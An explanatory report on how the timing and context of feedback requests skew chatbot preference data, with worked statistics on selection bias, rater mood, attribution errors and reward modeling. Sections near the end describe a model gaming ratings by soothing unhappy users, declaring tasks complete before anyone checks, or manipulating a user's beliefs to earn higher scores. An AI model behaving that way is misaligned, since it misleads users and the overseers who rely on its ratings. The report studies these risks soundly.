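# How the timing and context of feedback requests distort preference data

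## How AI services ask for feedback and use it

Preference data are records of which answers people liked or chose. AI companies use them to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to decide whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. Some records come from people the companies pay to compare answers. Others, called thumbs data, come from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a chatbot's reply.

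A user may rate a chatbot just after getting a program to run, while arguing with it about a refusal, or after turning to it in the middle of a bad night. The timing can affect which users give a rating, what mood they are in, what they think they are rating, and whether they know yet how the advice turned out. How much it matters depends partly on who chooses the timing and on what the company does with the rating.

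### The forms of request

The most familiar feedback tool is a pair of buttons under each answer. ChatGPT and Claude show a thumb up and a thumb down. Gemini's buttons read "Good response" and "Bad response", and a user who presses one can add a reason, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. These buttons are always visible, and a rating that a user gives through them without being asked is a volunteered rating. A solicited rating is a user's reply to a request that the service chose to show.

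| Form | Who chooses the moment | What the user judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumb buttons under each answer | The user | One answer |
| Pop-up question | The service | The chat so far, or the product |
| Side-by-side choice | The service | Two answers to the same prompt |
| End-of-session survey | The service, though the user's leaving may trigger it | The whole session |
| Later follow-up | The service | The advice and what came of it |

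A service that uses pop-ups can ask for feedback at very different moments. Quickchat AI, a small chatbot vendor, asks visitors for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after the chatbot's second message, after 30 minutes of inactivity, and when the visitor closes the chat. A visitor may have barely explained the problem by the second message, and may have solved it or given up after 30 minutes of inactivity. Microsoft occasionally shows survey requests in its office programs, and a user who answers, dismisses or ignores one does not see it again for a while.

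The side-by-side choice interrupts users by asking them to pick one of two responses to their prompt. AI Studio, a Google site for working with its Gemini models, occasionally asks for such a choice, according to Google's *Feedback*, and so does ChatGPT. In a forum post titled *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one annoyed ChatGPT user quoted the question ("Which response do you prefer?") and reported deleting the chat whenever it appears.

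An end-of-session survey, such as the question Quickchat AI shows when a chat closes, covers more than one answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, displays a similar question, "How is Claude doing this session?", and a setting controls how likely it is to appear.

Following up later is different because the service has to reach the user again. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) proposed going back to people who had received guidance, because chat transcripts do not show how they acted on it. The follow-ups would use Anthropic Interviewer, a tool with which Claude conducts research interviews. Anthropic treats the replies much as it treats other feedback and may use them to improve its models.

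Some feedback is partly volunteered and partly solicited. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe an example from ChatGPT's interface in May 2023. When a user regenerated an answer, the interface showed a question about whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. OpenAI wrote the question, but users triggered it by regenerating an answer, which they presumably seldom do when the first one suits them.

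In its guidance for AI products, Microsoft recommends asking users for feedback when a button on every output would be impractical or dangerous, or when a company wants feedback on one feature or from one group of users. The pitfalls it lists include asking at inopportune times, using a sampling strategy that biases the data, and leaving users unable to tell which output the question is about. Microsoft also warns that when feedback is volunteered, people with moderate views may not rate at all.

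### What companies may do with a rating

When a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the company often receives the whole conversation too. OpenAI may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out rates an answer, the company may still train on the entire conversation around that rating. OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts by default.

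Anthropic has similar terms for the consumer versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation around a thumb rating for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. If a Gemini user has turned off the Keep Activity setting, Google does not train on later chats unless the user sends feedback. In that case, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of the user's chats. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

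Under these rules, when people have otherwise opted out of training, the ordinary chats that can still be used are mostly ones they rated. Whatever prompts them to rate a chat therefore determines which of their conversations a model may learn from.

Some ratings cannot be used for training. When a Claude Code user answers the session question, Anthropic records only the rating, and choosing "Dismiss" also counts as a response. Claude Code may then ask for permission to look at the transcript. Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out training on the answer to either question. A badly timed survey could therefore mislead the people who run the product, but its answers could not be used directly to train the model.

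Policies describe what a company may do with feedback, not what it does or how much weight it gives to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also show the limits of what the company records. The stored conversation will show that the user argued with the chatbot three messages before rating it, but the company will not know that the user was exhausted, or found out the next day that the advice was wrong, unless the user typed it.

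### From a rating to a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes the whole process from collecting user feedback to using it. In the Meta AI chatbot, users can hold a finger on a message and attach a heart emoji, called the "Love Reaction". About one message in a thousand gets one.

The researchers first stored each response with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labeled it 1 if the user had attached a heart and 0 if not. The 0 label therefore includes answers that annoyed the user, good answers that the user didn't mark with a heart, and answers after which the user closed the app.

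Next comes a reward model: a model that developers train to predict human ratings or choices, and whose score they then use to train another model. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million labelled examples, and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent because hearts are otherwise so rare. For each example the training procedure tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

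$$L = -[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,]$$

Here *s* is the label and *p* is the model's predicted probability of a heart. If the user left a heart, only the first term counts, and the loss shrinks as *p* approaches 1. If the user didn't, only the second term counts, and the loss shrinks as *p* approaches 0.

Choices between two answers call for a different formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

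$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent, and when A leads by one point, it is about 73 percent. Neither formula has a term for when or why the person answered. A reward model can pick up these circumstances only to the extent that they show in the conversation it receives as input.

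The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Han and colleagues had the chatbot's model write four answers to a prompt, scored them and used the best one for the update, with a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. They also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and compared versions that gave the predicted heart a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

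OpenAI also combines many reward signals. For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please.

AI companies can use ratings to select training examples or test models, without using them as a reward in reinforcement learning. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user signals, including thumbs, hearts, written feedback and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They kept only the predicted thumb-up and the predicted continuation, and used them to help select examples for the next round of training. Anthropic has used rated conversations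 to test models. Its researchers took chats that users had shared through the feedback button, picked ones in which older models had flattered the user, and had newer models continue them.

Finally, companies use feedback to decide whether to release a model. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a model and compares what they do. Han and colleagues compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts, by counting hearts. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests that measured how much people used the characters. OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, along with safety checks and expert testers' impressions.

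A reward model can also screen candidate chatbots before users try them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, although this doesn't show why users gave hearts.

So the same kind of rating can be used both to train a model and to test whether it has improved. Randomly assigning users to versions of the model helps, because each version gets a similar mix of people and moods. But it does not correct the ratings if users tend to press the button for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the answer. A model that has learned to get good ratings for those reasons will also do well in the test.

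### Annotators and users

Companies also pay annotators to rate the answers they are assigned, following written guidelines. At Meta, Nie and colleagues gave annotators a description of the AI character, the conversation so far and one or more candidate replies. Some annotators judged the end of someone else's conversation, while others chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies turn by turn. They ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, rewrote poor ones and answered set questions, including whether the character had refused something unnecessarily.

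In one task, annotators had to challenge the character mildly to see whether it would keep to its description. Any resistance they met was part of the job, and they lost nothing by it, but the same resistance could make a user with a form due in an hour miss the deadline.

The two Meta teams drew different lessons from the contrast. Nie and colleagues used annotators' choices as their main reward signal and user signals as a secondary one, because they could control what went into the annotators' comparisons, while the user data remained noisy after heavy filtering. For example, they removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis. Han and colleagues also used annotators' judgments, to train their helpfulness and safety reward models, but added the hearts as a further reward because annotators apply the researchers' guidelines, while real users have their own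 goals.

Raters who are assigned responses judge them at fairly uniform moments, but they never needed the answers. Users did need them, but they rate at uneven moments and without guidelines. The interface still influences the feedback they give. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, argue that its feedback features encourage quick, frequent, individual comments on performance and discourage discussion among users.

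### Conflict, success and distress

In this subject, "conflict" can mean two things that are easily confused. The first is conflict between the user and the AI, as when the chatbot refuses a request, corrects a mistake or sticks to an opinion, and the user objects. The second is a conflict in the user's life that the user asks the chatbot for advice about, such as a quarrel with a partner or a dispute at work. The chatbot is not a party to the second kind, at least at the start.

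Anthropic's study of personal guidance sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 6 percent of them sought advice on what to do in the user's own life, and 12 percent of those concerned relationships. Users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. If a user describes an argument with a sister and protests when Claude declines to say that she was wrong, a thumbs-down at that point could fairly judge a weak answer, or it could express some of the user's anger at the sister.

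Some Claude models can end a chat as a last resort when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. The screen then offers a new chat and a "Give feedback" button, which Anthropic encourages users to press if they find the ending surprising. The service therefore invites feedback right after a conflict with the AI, though users choose whether to give it.

A service can ask for feedback just after something has worked, such as when the code runs or the letter is finished. App developers have long been advised to do this. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* recommends requesting a rating when users are "most likely to feel satisfaction", such as after they complete a task or a level, and allows at most three such prompts in 365 days. This timing makes sense for a developer who wants a good public score, but a company that wants to find out where its model fails would have reason to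 ask at other times as well.

Distress covers fear, grief, panic and crisis from any cause. It often accompanies conflict in the user's life, but it can also accompany illness or debt without any conflict. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so the feedback screen that follows an ended chat should not appear in those cases. The thumb buttons remain under each answer. Microsoft suggests that users of its consumer Copilot pause to reflect and check in with someone they trust if they find a conversation confusing or emotionally heavy.

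## Four ways the moment of asking changes a rating

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up a year's rent. The chatbot gets it wrong, then defends the mistake, and the user swears at it. Its next formula looks right, but when a pop-up then asks whether the last answer was helpful, the user presses thumbs-down.

The service has now recorded a thumbs-down for a formula that may well be correct. The moment of asking could have caused that rating in four ways.

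Perhaps the user answered the pop-up only because they were angry, and would otherwise have closed it. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people are more likely to rate some experiences than others. The rating can be fair, but ratings like it are overrepresented in the data. If every user had to answer, the effect would disappear.

Anger may also have made the user call the formula unhelpful when they would have called it helpful if calm. This is a state effect, in which the rater's mood or situation changes the rating. Making everybody answer would not remove it, since this user did answer. To detect it, a researcher would have to ask the user about the same formula when they are in a different state.

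The user may instead have no complaint about the last formula and be punishing the chatbot for the one before. This is an attribution error, in which the service records a rating for one answer but something else caused it, such as an earlier turn, a farewell or the way the text appeared. The same thumbs-down would have been accurate if the pop-up had asked about the whole conversation.

Finally, the user doesn't yet know whether the formula works. It may leave out December, an error nobody will notice until the tax return is due. An immediate rating, given before the rater knows the outcome, is therefore partly a forecast. A hindsight rating, given after the outcome, can differ from it even if the user was calm, the question was clear and everybody replied.

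Several of these effects can influence the same rating, and they don't always push it in the same direction. If the formula does leave out December, the user who gave a thumbs-down out of anger was right by accident.

Meta's engineers found attribution errors when they trained models to predict thumbs ratings for the company's AI characters. Nie and colleagues found that users often left an early clarifying question unrated and reacted to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor learned to rate long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and the predictor learned to rate flattery highly. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. These errors were among the reasons the team didn't use the predicted ratings directly as a reward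 in reinforcement learning.

The music app Piki is a rare case where the effect of timing can be studied with little selection, because listeners must rate each 30-second clip before hearing the next. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a trial that randomly assigned listeners to wait three, six or nine seconds before the "like" button unlocked. "Dislike" always unlocked after three seconds and "super-like" after twelve. The longer the wait for "like", the smaller its share of the ratings. Listeners who had already waited nine seconds were more willing to wait three more and give a super-like. The delay probably didn't change listeners' moods much, but it changed their situation by changing how much effort each rating took, so it counts as a state effect in the broad sense.

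### Who answers

The selection effect is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Let *p* be the true share of conversations that satisfy the user, *r*₁ the share of satisfied users who leave a rating, and *r*₀ the share of dissatisfied users who do. Assume for now that everyone who rates does so sincerely and about the right thing. Then a fraction *p·r*₁ of all conversations ends in a thumbs-up, a fraction (1−*p*)·*r*₀ ends in a thumbs-down, and

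$$\text{observed positive share}=\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0}$$

Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations, of which 8,000 satisfy the user. If 1 percent of satisfied users and 5 percent of dissatisfied users press a thumb button, the service collects 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. If the service instead shows a pop-up only after the 5,000 completed tasks, of which 4,750 are good and 250 are bad, one user in ten replies.

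| Method | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Positive share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumb button | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Pop-up after completed tasks | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Everyone rates | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |

The same chatbot looks mediocre when rated through the button, at 44 percent, and excellent when rated through the pop-up, at 95 percent. In the pop-up example, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally willing to reply, so the distortion comes entirely from whom the service asks. If all 5,000 users it asked replied, the result would still be 95 percent. A larger sample wouldn't help either, since with ten million conversations the button would still show 44 percent, with a smaller margin of error.

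The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of thumbs-up for each thumbs-down:

$$\text{observed odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

The true odds here are 4 to 1. Dissatisfied users are five times as likely to press the button, so the observed odds are a fifth of that, or 0.8 to 1. Doubling both response rates would produce the same misleading share, because only their ratio matters.

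### Why the missing ratings matter

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) introduced the classification statisticians use for this problem. Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing is unrelated to the data. A service would come close to this if it picked one conversation in a hundred by lottery and everyone it picked replied. Data are missing at random, a weaker condition despite the similar name, if the chance depends only on things the analyst can observe. For example, night-time users might reply less often than daytime users, but within each group satisfaction is unrelated to replying. An analyst who knows the hour of each conversation can correct for that.

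Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst accounts for everything recorded. Thumbs ratings are missing not at random when unhappy users are more likely to leave one than happy users.

Whether people rate something can depend strongly on their opinion of it. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed 5,400 listeners of Yahoo's online radio service, LaunchCast, who could rate any song as it played. About 65 percent said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Ninety-four percent said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78 percent for songs they hated and 37 percent for songs they felt neutral about.

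The researchers then gave each listener ten randomly chosen songs to rate. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer than among the ratings the same people had volunteered. Part of the gap arose because listeners could steer their stations toward music they liked, so they heard more of it in ordinary use. State effects seem to have played little part. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and in ordinary use, and the two ratings agreed well. The survey ratings differed from the volunteered ones mainly in which songs they covered.

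A company can't work out what share of its users are satisfied from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down alone. The 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down in the example fit a chatbot that satisfies 80 percent of users, if 1 percent of satisfied users and 5 percent of dissatisfied users respond. They also fit one that satisfies 44 percent, if both groups respond at a rate of 1.8 percent, or one that satisfies 20 percent, if the rates are 4 and 1.25 percent. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as a problem of two equations with three unknowns. The company knows how many people rated and how many of those ratings were positive, but it needs the satisfaction rate *p* and the two response rates, *r*₁ and *r*₀.

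To see how large the error could get, they simulated users who rated only some of the answers in a public collection of AI answers, with GPT-4 scores standing in for true quality. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. About 62 percent of the answers were good, but only 26 percent of the simulated ratings were positive. Since the researchers chose the response rates, the result shows how much such rates can distort ratings, not how real users behave. They also cite a real product with 34 percent positive feedback and a reported true quality of 83 percent. That comparison is weak evidence because it comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the higher figure seems to be an estimate from a correction method. A company needs outside information about response rates to weight the ratings or at least put bounds on the true quality.

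The distortion gets worse if a company treats silence as a bad mark, as Han and colleagues did when they labeled every message without a heart as 0. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat liking an answer and acting on that liking as separate variables. This gives four groups of users: those who like the answer and would act on it, those who like it but wouldn't act, those who dislike it but would have acted had they liked it, and those who dislike it and wouldn't have acted either way. Only the first group leaves a positive record, such as copied text, and the other three look the same in the data.

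The tendency to act also depends on the task. People copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply from a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. Suppose 60 percent of users like a factual answer and 5 percent of those copy it, while 90 percent like a chatty reply and 1 percent of those copy it. Then 3 percent of all users copy the factual answer and 0.9 percent copy the chatty reply, so a reward model trained on copying will score the less popular answer higher. Nie and colleagues noticed that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so much that a reward model could predict ratings fairly well from the kind of task alone.

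### Comparing two models

A company that only wants to know which of two models is better can still rank them correctly if the response rates are the same for both. Suppose model A satisfies 80 percent of users and model B satisfies 85 percent, and that for each model, 1 percent of satisfied users and 5 percent of dissatisfied users leave a rating. A then scores 44 percent and B scores 53 percent. B still ranks higher, but its lead appears to be nine points instead of five.

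Medical researchers know this problem from case-control studies, which recruit some people because they have a disease and others because they don't. The share of sick people in such a study reflects the recruiting and has little to do with how common the disease is. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) explains that researchers can't recover the difference between two groups' risks, or the ratio of those risks, but they can recover the odds ratio. According to *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011), this is because the odds ratio does not depend on how common the outcome is overall, which selective recruiting may change. In the chatbot example, B's odds of satisfying a user are 1.42 times A's, both in reality and in the thumbs data.

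The catch is a condition that *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022) spells out for medical treatments: the treatment must not change the ratio of selection rates between outcomes. With chatbots, the model is the treatment. Suppose B gets things done quickly and its satisfied users leave without a word, so that only 0.5 percent of them rate. B's share falls to

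$$\frac{0.85\times0.005}{0.85\times0.005+0.15\times0.05}\approx 36\%$$

and it loses to A's 44 percent, although it satisfies more people. Randomly assigning users to the two models doesn't prevent this, because the models themselves can make users more or less inclined to press the button. Before trusting a comparison based on thumbs, it would therefore help to check whether the two models collect ratings at similar rates per conversation. Similar totals wouldn't prove that *r*₁/*r*₀ is the same for both, but a large difference would be a reason for suspicion.

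### Choosing between two answers

Side-by-side choices have an advantage over thumbs because only the difference between the two answers' scores matters in the Bradley–Terry model. If a bad mood takes one point off both scores, the difference stays the same. A thumb rates only one answer, so the same mood can turn an up into a down. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the training loss also depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score changes nothing. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the process of training a new model from ratings.)

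Random moods can be harmless too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the day of the week. The paper proves that if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer, a reward model with enough data will still rank the answers by their average value to people.

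But a mood can also change what people care about. Suppose an answer's score is its accuracy plus *w* times its agreeableness. Answer A has accuracy 2 and agreeableness 0, and answer B has accuracy 1 and agreeableness 0.5. A calm user with *w* = 1 scores A at 2 and B at 1.5, and chooses A 62 percent of the time. A user who has just had an argument and has *w* = 3 still scores A at 2 but scores B at 2.5, and chooses A only 38 percent of the time. Subtraction can't remove this reversal, because the answers differ in agreeableness, the quality whose weight the mood changed.

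If a fifth of the choices come from people who have just had an argument, A wins 57 percent of the time overall. A reward model fitted to these choices puts A ahead by about 0.3 points instead of 0.5, however many choices the company collects.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), moods that vary independently around a stable preference average out as noise. But if a fraction *f* of choices comes from people in an altered state, and that state shifts their probability of choosing an answer by *δ*, the answer's overall share of choices shifts by *f·δ*, even if all the raters are independent. If raters also share a mood, the shift gets no bigger, but the data contain less information than the number of raters suggests. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about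 as much information as 48 independent raters. The paper is about paid annotators working under strain. It offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no direct evidence that such shifts occur. The same arithmetic applies to users, for instance if an outage annoys thousands of them on the same afternoon.

Paired choices also don't record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for students from poorer families, is very valuable to a minority and mildly annoying to the richer majority. Each choice records only which answer won, so the majority prevails and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. A user's state can divide people in the same way. If a helpline number is clutter to nine users and vital to a tenth who is in crisis, nine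 of the ten side-by-side choices will favor the answer without it.

The other kinds of distortion also remain. The annoyed ChatGPT user who deleted the chat whenever the question appeared made no choice that could be counted. When someone picks the left-hand answer to make the question go away, the layout caused the choice, so counting it as a preference is an attribution error. If both formulas look right but one leaves out December, the user can't yet tell which one to prefer.

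### When the model can affect the moment

Training can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large change in behavior. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a fifth of the choices come from people whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. An even contest becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model's score for that kind of answer rises by about 0.12 relative to its rival. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds that the model gives the favored answer by

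$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where Δ*r* is the change in the score difference and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. An answer that the model used to give as often as its rival would become more than three times as common.

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this chain on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They wrote prompts in which the user holds a false belief, collected 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts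 where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment doesn't show where the reward models got their bias, because they measured it in finished models.

They conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the misconception in it. This is normal in a product, where someone who asks for advice about a quarrel also rates the advice, often while the quarrel is still going on. The conjecture fits the worked example above, in which a quarrel raises the weight on agreeableness, but they did not test it.

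A chatbot also affects the user's mood, and it can affect whether the user rates at all. Under the selection formula, a model can therefore raise its positive share without satisfying more people. Suppose the model from the first example learns to soothe dissatisfied users, so that 2 percent of them press thumbs-down instead of 5. It now collects 80 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and its positive share rises from 44 to 67 percent, though 2,000 people are as badly served as before. If a pop-up appears after completed tasks, a model could gain by announcing that a task is complete while the user is still pleased and before anyone has checked the work. It could also gain by saying a cheerful goodbye when people tend to press thumbs-up. A model can learn to do these things without planning to, because training reinforces whatever came before good ratings.

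Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they rate each of the AI's actions, and those actions can change the state. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over two steps the ratings sum to zero, and over three or more the AI does better by converting him. For a simple class of cases with two possible states, they also prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average ratings afterward are higher than the AI could have gotten without it.

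Much of the training in use today scores one answer at a time, which rules out slow campaigns like the one against Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some kinds of influence work immediately. Their example is clickbait, which gets a high rating now and reduces trust later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for the lost trust. Flattery just before a pop-up would be similar.

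### Which moment's preference counts

So far, this report has treated the calm user's choice as the true one and the angry user's as a distortion. The selection formula similarly takes *p*, the share of satisfied users, as fixed. But people can be satisfied at one time and not at another. If 1,000 of the 8,000 satisfied users in the example later find out that the answers they received were wrong, *p* is 80 percent on the day and 70 percent in hindsight. Even if every user responded, the company would still have to decide which of the two it should measure.

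One view is that a rating given in anger is an error. The user's mood doesn't affect whether the formula adds up the rent correctly, and the user may well disown the thumbs-down an hour later. The company will also use the rating to train a model that mostly answers people who aren't angry.

The opposing view is that an angry rating expresses a real preference at that moment. The angry person was the one using the product, and people under pressure may have good reasons to want something different, such as a short answer without a lecture. If companies discarded angry ratings, they would lose many justified complaints and build chatbots that suit people who are already calm. Carroll and colleagues explain that rating each moment as it happens rests on the idea that only the current self's evaluation should matter, because that self is "the one experiencing that moment".

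They illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The obvious rules for deciding between the two Alices all have costs:

- If the AI goes by each moment's rating, it has a reason to change how people feel, as with Bob.
- If it goes by the final rating, it can draw on what people have learned, but it has even more freedom to influence them, since nobody asks what they thought at the start.
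- If it goes by the initial preference, Alice keeps to her diet, but someone who begins with a harmful view stays locked into it.
- If the designers pick out one state as the right one, they have to say why it is right, and the formal model can't tell them.

They also propose a stricter rule, under which the AI may act only in ways that every one of a person's possible selves would find at least as good as having no AI. In some cases, including Bob's, the AI would have to do nothing. They compare eight rules and conclude that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

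The value of thumbs data depends largely on what caused the anger and what the company does with the rating. The user with the spreadsheet was angry because the chatbot had defended a mistake. That thumbs-down is a sound judgment of the conversation, and a company that dismissed it as emotional noise would lose a complaint it needs to hear. But the rating is almost useless for judging the second formula. If the anger had come from a bad day at work, the company would learn little about the chatbot from the rating, though it might still learn what angry people like to read.

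Information about what people prefer when angry is useful if the reward model can detect the anger from the conversation, because it can then learn that preference without applying it to everyone else. Knowing that an angry user wants agreement does not settle whether the user should get it, since the user may think differently the next morning.

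## Survey experiments on mood, memory and question order

Since the 1980s, psychologists and survey researchers have tested how people's ratings change when the experimenter alters their mood, the order of the questions or the way an experience ends. Nearly everyone in these experiments answers, so there is little selection effect, and differences between groups come from the rater's state or the question. Most of the experiments are about life satisfaction or memories of pain, and only the most recent deal with data for AI.

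### Mood and life satisfaction

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested the idea that people may judge how satisfied they are with their lives by their current mood. In the first of two experiments, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a recent happy or sad event in detail. The experimenters told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, others that it made people elated, and the rest nothing. Students who had described a sad event reported being less satisfied with their lives, but the effect shrank if they could blame the room for their mood.

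In the second experiment, interviewers who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned 84 people at the University of Illinois, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of cloud and rain. Some interviewers went straight to the questions about life satisfaction. Others first asked in passing how the weather was, or said they were studying how weather affects mood. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather.

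Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the gap at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. For comparison, people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ by about 1.5 points on the same scale. The estimate is based on about 14 people for each combination of two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call.

Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, later explained why moods should affect unrelated judgments more than emotions do. A bad mood usually has no obvious cause, so people can mistake it for a reaction to whatever they are judging. Anger is about something in particular, so it is harder to misattribute. They suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into irritation and people no longer connect it to its cause. If they are right, a user who is furious about a refusal will mostly blame the refusal, but if still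 irritable an hour later, may rate a different answer lower without knowing why.

The weather effect has not held up in large samples. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared the life satisfaction of almost a million Americans with the weather on the day of the interview and found no systematic influence, as Lucas (2018) recounts in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. They also found no bigger effects on unseasonable days or on days sunnier or cloudier than the ones before. Another team matched 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey to weather records and found almost no effect.

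These studies differ from the original in ways that could matter. The first sunny day of spring may lift people's mood more than the fiftieth sunny day of summer. Simonsohn replies that the 1983 result came from people being unhappier on the rainy days, not happier on the sunny ones, and that those rainy days came several days into a rainy spell and so resembled the days before them. The Australians also answered many other questions first, which may have used up the effect of their mood. But the Illinois students had also been making judgments for hours before they were phoned.

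*How weather conditions affect well-being*, a 2025 review, cites a later German survey in which people did report higher life satisfaction in good weather. Schwarz has also objected that the 1983 study was about people misreading their moods, and that the weather studies didn't measure mood at all. His objection is fair, because weather seems to change mood very little. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, describes a study of 10 million Facebook users in which rain reduced positive posts and increased negative ones, each by about 1 percent. If so, even a million interviews on rainy and dry days can't reveal much about how a bad mood affects people's answers.

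Changing people's mood directly is the better test. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine replications of the mood experiments, with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most of the effects were not statistically significant. According to Lucas, the pooled difference between people in good and bad moods was about 0.15 standard deviations, while the original studies had typically found differences of 1 to 2.5.

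So the mood effect is less than a tenth of its original size, and the weather effect is close to zero. If the groups differed by 1.5 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person in the good-mood group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person in the bad-mood group about 86 percent of the time. With a difference of 0.15, that falls to about 54 percent, barely above chance.

The early results were open to doubt even before anyone repeated the experiments. The studies that Yap and colleagues reviewed had an average of 11 people per group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The reported effects were also implausibly large. A sad memory is supposed to lower the rating by lowering mood, so it should affect the rating less than it affects mood. If the memory lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood lowers the rating by 0.3 standard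 deviations, the rating should fall by 0.3 standard deviations. In the published studies, ratings changed at least as much as mood usually does in such experiments.

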